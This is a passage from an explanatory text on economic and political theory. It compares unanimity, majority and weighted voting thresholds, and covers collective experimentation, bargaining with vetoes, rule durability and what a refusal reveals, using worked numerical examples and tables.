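| Cost to each faction, as a share of the benefit | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 |

When the project is cheap, B risks little by approving it and doesn't wait. As the cost rises, B waits longer, so news is more likely to arrive and stop the project. Above a cost of 0.25, A's patience limits how long B can wait, and it runs out sooner as the cost rises further. At a cost of 0.50, the project is worth nothing to the two factions combined, yet they are more likely to approve it than one that costs half as much.

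For the same reason, a faction may benefit from proposing something that favors it less. If both regions are patient and the railway costs each of them 0.3, choosing a route that cuts region A's chance of getting the factory from 50 to 40 percent raises the chance of approval from 0.71 to 0.86. Region B gains and region A loses nothing. Region A also gains when the cost is low enough for B's impatience to determine the timing.

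Ginzburg finds that a compulsory waiting period never raises the factions' total payoff. A deadline usually raises it if the factions would otherwise delay, except when faction A has few members and the project is costly. These conclusions depend on the news being only about who gains, so they don't justify rushing a project whose total value is in doubt.

### Trying a project out

Sometimes the parties can learn about a project only by launching it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) studies groups that try out a project and can return to the status quo at any time. In the main version of the model, whether the project suits one party is independent of whether it suits the others, and each party can find out only while the project is running.

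A party that agrees to a trial faces two risks. It may lose from the project while the others have enough votes to continue, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or it may gain from the project but see the others end it, which he calls winner frustration. Requiring everyone's consent to continue removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration most severe.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose each party would gain 1 a year with probability 0.6 and lose 1 a year with probability 0.4, and a very short trial reveals everyone's payoff. The table gives each party's expected yearly payoff after the trial under three arrangements.

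| Parties | Binding launch, whatever the trial shows | Any party may withdraw and end the project | Binding agreement to continue if the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.25 |

Two parties lose nothing by keeping their vetoes, because their combined payoff is positive only when both gain. Five or more parties would do better to launch the project permanently and ignore the trial, since someone will almost certainly veto the project after a trial.

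Most trials take longer than this, and a veto can then end them too early. Suppose a joint research program costs each of two firms 1 a year. If the program suits a firm, that firm gets a discovery worth 4 every two years on average. Otherwise it gets nothing. The program initially has an even chance of suiting each firm, and both firms discount future income at 10 percent a year.

Under Strulovici's equations, a firm running such a program alone would give up after 3.6 years without a discovery, when its chance of being suited had fallen to 14 percent. Two firms with vetoes would give up after 2.0 years if neither had made a discovery, when each firm's chance of being suited was still 27 percent. Each firm has less reason to continue because, even if its own research succeeds, the other may end the program.

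If one firm makes a discovery in those two years, the other becomes more willing to continue and does so until its own chance falls to 14 percent. The second firm benefits because the first will no longer end the program, even though the first firm's success is not evidence about the second's own prospects. The two firms abandon 35 percent of the programs that would have suited both of them, while a firm deciding alone would abandon 17 percent of the programs that suited it.

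Strulovici shows that under unanimity, where each party can stop the project, the parties never reject a trial that has a higher expected payoff than the status quo. Under majority rule they sometimes reject such a trial, because a party fears that the others will continue the project without its consent.

The parties can do better still by agreeing at the outset on when to stop. Strulovici proves that if they start with identical prospects and can bind themselves to a policy that treats them all alike, they choose the one that maximizes their total payoff. They can carry it out by requiring more yes votes as time passes, since a project that is good for the group should have more known winners the longer it runs. But they have to set all the voting thresholds in advance. If they choose each one as they go, those who haven't yet gained will choose one that suits only themselves.

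Payments can also keep a trial going. Bowen and Anesi find in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules* that a committee without veto players can experiment optimally if it can redistribute even small amounts among its members. When some members have vetoes, the committee needs to be able to redistribute more.

Binding people in advance may work less well in practice than in theory. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) tested a simplified version of Strulovici's model in the laboratory. In theory, groups do best when they cannot vote partway through the trial, but in the experiment, groups that could do so by simple majority did better.

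## When does unanimity choose better than a lower threshold?

Signing early avoids most vetoes, but many groups decide only after their members know what they want. Such a group could instead require fewer yes votes.

Suppose that the project is fixed, that each of n parties privately knows its own payoff, and that they can't pay one another. Each party either gains 1 or loses L. If k parties gain, the total payoff is k − (n − k)L, which is positive when

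k/n > L/(1 + L).

If losses are as large as gains, the group should launch when more than half of its members gain. If losses are three times as large, it should launch when more than three-quarters do.

Unanimity therefore maximizes the total payoff only if a single party's loss at least cancels the gains of all the others. With one loser, the other n − 1 parties gain 1 each, so the loss L must be at least n − 1. In a group of ten, each loser would have to lose at least nine times as much as each winner gains.

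*Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (Malyshev, 2019) gives a short proof that the formula still holds when payoffs vary in size, provided they are independent draws from one distribution. The average gain then replaces 1, and the average loss replaces L. The threshold does not depend on how likely each party is to gain.

According to *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025), a rule that also took into account how much the parties say they care would do no better here. If reporting a larger gain made a launch more likely, every party that stood to gain would report the largest gain possible.

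In the example with payoffs between −1 and 3, the average gain is 1.5 and the average loss is 0.5, so the best threshold is one-quarter of the parties. Ten parties should therefore launch the project whenever at least three gain.

| Yes votes needed, out of 10 | Chance of a launch | Expected payoff per party | Chance that a given party ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.08 | 0 |
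| 9 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.9996 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of three, a simple vote gives the parties nearly everything that costless bargaining would. Letting the group overrule just one objector helps about as much as the best scheme of side payments under unanimity, which gives each party 0.32.

Unanimity does better when losses are large and the group is small. If payoffs ranged from −3 to 1, the best threshold would be three-quarters of the parties. A group of two or three should therefore require everyone's consent, while a group of four would do equally well requiring three or four yes votes. A group of ten should require only eight.

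Majority rule can also be worse than never launching a project. Malyshev describes a group of 21 with normally distributed payoffs. If the average payoff is between 0.27 and 0.85 standard deviations below zero, the projects that a majority approves harm the group on average. Unanimity can't have this effect when the parties know their own payoffs.

### Why majority rule is the usual benchmark

The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed judging a voting rule by how often it gives a member the opposite of what the member wants. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that simple majority rule is the only threshold that minimizes this frequency, if members vote independently and don't know their future preferences.

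Suppose each of five members is independently as likely to favor a motion as to oppose it. Under majority rule, a member is on the losing side 31 percent of the time. Under unanimity, nobody has to accept a motion they oppose, but a motion that a member favors fails 15 times out of 16. Since each member favors a motion half the time, they are on the losing side 47 percent of the time.

Under Rae's criterion, missing a good project is exactly as bad as suffering a bad one (L = 1). The theorem therefore doesn't count against a veto over a project whose harm would be much worse than missing a good one. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, note that any threshold can be best when the stakes are lopsided.

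Schmitz and Tröger study choices between two alternatives that are equally attractive in advance, and allow the members' preferences to be correlated. If strong support from one member makes strong support from the others more likely, majority rule remains the best of the rules under which each member does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Majority rule can stop being the best of these rules if minorities care more. Suppose three members split two to one, and the member in the minority cares three times as much as each of the others. Siding with the minority would be best, but a rule that did so would lead members to vote against what they wanted. Tossing a coin whenever they split is better than majority rule.

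Correlation can also make unanimity best in a large group. Suppose a dam benefits each of ten villages by 1 unless it floods them, and flooding does 12 in total damage, however many villages share it. Even if only one village floods, the others gain only 9 in total, so the villages should build the dam only if it floods none of them. Each flooded village loses more when fewer are flooded, but a vote count doesn't measure the size of those losses.

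### Who should have a veto

A single threshold is crude when the parties' stakes differ. Let gᵢ be party i's average gain when it gains and ℓᵢ its average loss when it loses. If the payoffs are independent, the project's expected total payoff is positive when the supporters' combined g exceeds the opponents' combined ℓ. Launching the project in those cases is the same as giving each party gᵢ + ℓᵢ votes and requiring the supporters to have more votes than the sum of all the ℓs.

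In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) show that a weighted vote of this kind maximizes the total among all rules under which parties will answer honestly. Schmitz and Tröger describe related work by Barberà and Jackson, in which each voter represents a population. The best weight then depends on how well the representative's vote reflects what those people stand to gain or lose. Barberà and Jackson compare their results with the voting weights in the Council of the European Union.

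A party should have a veto if its average loss is at least as large as the sum of the other parties' average gains. Unanimity is best only if this holds for every party.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim give an example with three members. Two of them each gain 10 or lose 100, and the third gains or loses 1, with even odds in each case. Unanimity is the best rule that only counts votes, with an expected total payoff of about 2.6. But the third member blocks half the projects that both of the others want, to avoid a loss of 1. Giving vetoes to only the first two would raise the expected total to 5.

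A homeowners' association may have to treat all its members alike, so it can't take away only the third member's veto. Azrieli and colleagues construct a rule that gets the same result by having members report how strongly they favor or oppose the project. The project launches if the reports are 10, 10 and −1, but also if all three members report −100. This strange second provision ensures that the third member can't change the chance of a launch by misreporting, and in the limiting case honest members never trigger it.

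The rule depends on everybody knowing the exact probabilities, and Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if honesty had to be each member's best choice whatever the others report. In practice, an association would do better to decide in advance which kinds of project need whose consent. With only two members the problem doesn't arise, because the best rule is then always either unanimity or approval by a single yes vote, as Azrieli and colleagues prove.

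### A reason that doesn't depend on totals

So far, we have judged rules by the total gain they produce, but no party receives that total. In the table for ten parties, the threshold with the largest total leaves any given party worse off a quarter of the time, while unanimity never does. We can establish that unanimity harms nobody by their own judgment without deciding whether a gain of 3 to one household makes up for a loss of 1 to another.

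The best reply is that parties who are alike in advance don't need to make that comparison either. As Schmitz and Tröger point out, they all rank the rules the same way before they learn their payoffs. Each of the ten would choose an expected payoff of 1.00, with some risk of a loss, over a safe 0.08. The reply is convincing for a group that will vote on many modest projects, since gains on some will offset losses on others. It is much weaker for a household that could lose its home, or for a party that already knows it will usually be in the minority.

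*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) argues that societies aiming to maximize total welfare should consider requiring more votes for change when people are already doing well, which existing voting rules do not do. For example, if everyone is at 80 on a welfare scale from 0 to 100, nobody can gain more than 20 but anyone can lose up to 80. If gains and losses are spread evenly over those ranges, the best threshold is 80 percent. If everyone were at 20 instead, it would be 20 percent.

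### Better offers under unanimity

In all these comparisons, the project is the same under every rule. But if someone has to propose the terms, a group that is harder to satisfy may get a better proposal. Bond and Eraslan (2006), in *Bargaining collectively*, study a proposer who makes a large group one offer, with the same terms for every member. Their later paper, *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, shows that unanimity can make both the group and the proposer better off.

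In the paper's main example, the owner of an indebted firm offers his creditors a share of its future cash flow in place of their debts. The cash flow will be 100 or 200, with equal probability. If the creditors refuse, they liquidate the firm and get 100, while the owner gets V from his next-best option. If they accept, he keeps the remaining cash flow and gets 120 from continuing to run the firm. V is below 120, so keeping the firm going always produces a larger total payoff than liquidating it.

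Each creditor has some private evidence about the cash flow. Under majority rule, a large group of creditors votes as if it knew the truth. The owner can offer them half, which they accept only if the cash flow is 200, or everything, which they always accept. Offering half gives him ½ × (100 + 120) + ½V = 110 + V/2, and offering everything gives him 120. He therefore offers half unless V is below 20.

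Under unanimity, an offer of half fails because some creditor will have bad news. Suppose a creditor with the worst possible evidence thinks there is a one-third chance that the cash flow will be 200. To that creditor, an offer of three-quarters is worth ⅓ × 150 + ⅔ × 75 = 100, just enough to accept. If all the creditors accept this offer whatever their evidence, nobody learns anything from the others' consent, so even the most pessimistic creditor has no reason to refuse. Three-quarters is the owner's best offer, and he expects 120 + ½ × 50 + ½ × 25 = 157.5.

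| Owner's outside option, V | Owner expects, majority | Owner expects, unanimity | Creditors expect, majority | Creditors expect, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 157.5 | 150 | 112.5 |
| 60 | 140 | 157.5 | 100 | 112.5 |
| 110 | 165 | 157.5 | 100 | 112.5 |

If V is between 20 and 95, both sides prefer unanimity. The creditors get a better offer, and the owner no longer faces a one-in-two chance of losing the firm. Unanimity pools evidence badly, as the jury model showed, but here that failure keeps the owner from making a low offer. Unanimity does expose the creditors to a loss, since they get only 75 if the cash flow turns out to be 100. Their vetoes don't prevent this because no creditor knows enough to use one.

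Unanimity hurts the creditors when the owner would have made a generous offer anyway. In the earlier paper, Bond and Eraslan consider a firm whose cash flow will be 150 or 200 and whose owner gets nothing from liquidation and no extra benefit from running the firm. Under majority rule, he offers two-thirds. The creditors always accept this offer, which is worth 117 to them on average. Under unanimity, they would always accept somewhat less. If the worst evidence is as strong as before, they would all accept 60 percent, which is worth 105 on average.

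These results assume that the creditors don't share their evidence before voting. If creditors with identical interests shared all of it, they would vote the same way under either rule, and the owner would go back to offering half when V is 60. The creditors would then expect 100 instead of 112.5, so they would do better not to talk. Bond and Eraslan also focus on large groups, although their simulations suggest that the results are often a good approximation for groups of ten.

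### Tougher bargaining under unanimity

The owner can make only one offer, with the same terms for every creditor. In the bargaining game that Piazolo and Vanberg study, the proposer can offer each party different terms and may get to make a second proposal if the first fails. The possibility of a second proposal makes it worth voting no to get a larger offer, but only under unanimity.

The proposer has 1 to divide and faces two responders. If the talks break down, she gets nothing and each responder gets a payoff that only he knows, which is either low or high with equal probability. She needs one responder's vote under majority rule and both responders' votes under unanimity. If her first proposal fails, the talks break down with some probability. Otherwise she makes a final proposal.

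Suppose the two possible breakdown values are 0.2 and 0.45, and the chance of a second round is one-half. Under majority rule, the proposer offers one responder 0.225 and the other nothing. Even a responder with a breakdown value of 0.45 accepts the offer. If he refuses, he has an even chance of getting 0.45 from a breakdown, but if the talks continue, he gets nothing because the proposer turns to the other responder.

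Under unanimity, the proposer can't leave anyone out, so a responder who seems hard to satisfy gets a better offer in the second round. In the first round, she offers one responder 0.45, which he accepts whatever his type. She offers the other 0.2625, which he accepts only if his breakdown value is low. A low type would accept 0.2 in a single vote, but refusing in the first round would make him look like a high type. The talks would then have an even chance of continuing, and if they did, she would offer him 0.45 and the other responder 0.2, with an even chance that both accept. This chance of a better deal is worth 0.0625 to him, so she has to offer him that much more than 0.2 to get him to reveal his type by accepting.

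| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| First offers to the responders | 0.225 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.2625 |
| Chance that the talks break down | 0 | 0.375 |
| Proposer expects | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| Each responder expects, on average | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Expected total | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Majority rule produces the larger total, but the responders average less under it than the 0.325 each they would have averaged if nobody had proposed anything. Under unanimity, they average more than 0.325.

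A more likely second round widens the gap between the rules. A responder will accept less under majority rule, because he is more afraid of being left out, and will demand more under unanimity, because pretending to be a high type is more likely to benefit him. Under unanimity, the proposer can save money by securing one vote first. In the example, a low type who wasn't sure of the other responder's vote would demand the full 0.45, because the proposal might fail even if he voted yes, and his vote would reveal that he could have accepted less.

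Piazolo and Vanberg find that bargaining is more likely to break down under unanimity than under majority rule, except in a narrow range of cases. The proposer generally prefers majority rule, while the responders usually prefer unanimity. The higher risk of breakdown supports Buchanan and Tullock's worry about holdouts, but the responders' preference suggests that those with vetoes have good reason to keep them.

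Piazolo and Vanberg tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment published in 2025. Under unanimity, responders did vote no to appear tougher, and groups reached agreement less often than under majority rule. The evidence on majority rule only partly matched the theory. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that vetoes encourage posturing than to the claim that fear of exclusion leads responders to accept less for their votes.

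### Leaving some parties out

A lower threshold can let bad projects through when a proposer can tax the parties whose votes she doesn't need. Take the bridge that costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 20 to three groups. Suppose the first group sets the agenda, everyone knows these values, and no group can be charged more than 50.

Under unanimity, the first group charges the second group 40 and the third group 20, pays 30 itself and gains 30. If it needs only one other vote, it charges the second group 40 and the third group 50, so it gets the bridge for nothing and the third group loses 30.

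Now suppose the bridge is worth only 30, 20 and 10 to the three groups, less in total than it costs. If the first group needs only one other vote, it can charge the second group 20 and the third group 50, pay 20 itself and gain 10. Under unanimity, nobody would build it.

*Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2025) analyzes an agenda-setter who chooses the size of a public project and everyone's contribution without knowing how much the others value the project. In this model, requiring fewer votes never makes the project smaller. Valvassori Bolgè contrasts this result with a model by Gersbach and colleagues, in which everyone's values are known and requiring more votes never makes the project smaller.

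The agenda-setter chooses whose votes to seek based on the default, which is the project that goes ahead if the vote fails. If the default is very small, she seeks the votes of those who value the project most. If it is large, she seeks the votes of those who value it least. If it is in between, she may seek votes from both groups and leave out those whose valuations fall in the middle.

She may also have to consider the parties she leaves out. If she needs honest reports only from her supporters, she can choose them at random and tax everyone else as heavily as allowed. If she needs honest reports from everyone, she must give even the parties she outvotes a reason to tell the truth, and this affects the size of the project.

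### Would informed parties agree to change the rule?

The ten parties with payoffs between −1 and 3 would all agree, before learning their payoffs, to replace unanimity with a threshold of three. Schmitz and Tröger describe a test by Barberà and Jackson, which calls a rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it. Unanimity fails the test here because all ten would vote to replace it.

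The answer changes once each party knows its own payoff. Suppose all ten parties must consent to replace unanimity with a lower threshold. Any party that would lose from the project votes against the change, because a lower threshold could only hurt it. The change therefore passes only if all ten would gain from the project, in which case they would have launched it under unanimity anyway.

The lower threshold is just as hard to remove. If switching to unanimity requires everyone's consent, any party that would gain from the project has no reason to agree. The switch passes only if nobody would gain, in which case the project would fail under either rule.

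In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983), Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson call a decision rule durable if the parties, knowing their own types, would never unanimously approve replacing it with another. Both rules in the example are durable, so the group keeps whichever it starts with. It needs outside authority to lower the threshold at this stage, such as the Oklahoma law that let 63 percent of an oil field's owners bind the rest.

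Holmström and Myerson also show that an efficient rule need not be durable. People can reveal what they know by proposing to change a rule, or by not proposing to. The following example, which is not theirs, shows how this can undo a useful arrangement.

Two firms could build either a factory or a warehouse together. Each firm is one of two equally likely types and knows its own type.

| | Payoff from the factory | Payoff from the warehouse |
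|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, if it wants the factory | 1 | −1 |
| Firm 1, if it wants the warehouse | −4 | 5 |
| Firm 2, if flexible | 2 | −1 |
| Firm 2, if cautious | 1 | −2 |

Under the existing rule, firm 2 first decides whether to join, and firm 1 then chooses the project. A flexible firm 2 expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 from joining and joins, while a cautious one expects −0.5 and stays out. The expected total is 1.75.

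Now suppose firm 1 can suggest a change. If it wants the factory, it can propose that they drop the rule and build the factory. Both types of firm 2 agree, and firm 1's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. But if firm 1 suggests nothing, firm 2 can tell that firm 1 wants the warehouse, and even a flexible firm 2 refuses to join. They never build the warehouse, although it would have produced a total of 4 with a flexible partner. The expected total falls to 1.25.

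Before learning its type, firm 1 would have expected a payoff of 1.5 under the old rule and 0.5 if it could suggest a change. It would have done better to sign a contract that banned amendments, even ones both firms would later want.

### What a refusal reveals

In *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1995), Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey examined how a party's refusal of an agreement tells the others something about that party, which may change how they behave afterward. An agreement therefore has to be better for each party than both what it expects under the status quo and what it expects after refusing.

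Suppose firm 1 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A joint venture would give firm 1 a payoff of 5 and firm 2 a payoff of 2. If the firms don't form the venture, firm 2 must either fight firm 1 for a market or leave it.

| | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 fights a strong firm 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Firm 2 fights a weak firm 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Firm 2 leaves the market to a strong firm 1 | 6 | 0 |
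| Firm 2 leaves the market to a weak firm 1 | 3 | 0 |

At even odds, firm 2 expects 0.5 from a fight, so it would fight. Both types of firm 1 prefer the venture to a fight, and the agreement seems to satisfy everyone.

But suppose firm 2 would take a refusal as a sign of strength and leave the market. A strong firm 1 would then get 6 instead of 5 by refusing, while a weak firm 1 would get only 3 and so would still sign. Firm 2's conclusion would be correct, since only a strong firm 1 would refuse. To be sure of the strong firm's consent, the venture has to give it 6, which leaves firm 2 with 1.

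A refusal has this value when the parties will compete or bargain again after a failed vote, as Piazolo and Vanberg's responders do. It has none when they vote once on a fixed project, because the status quo then gives each party zero whatever the others believe.
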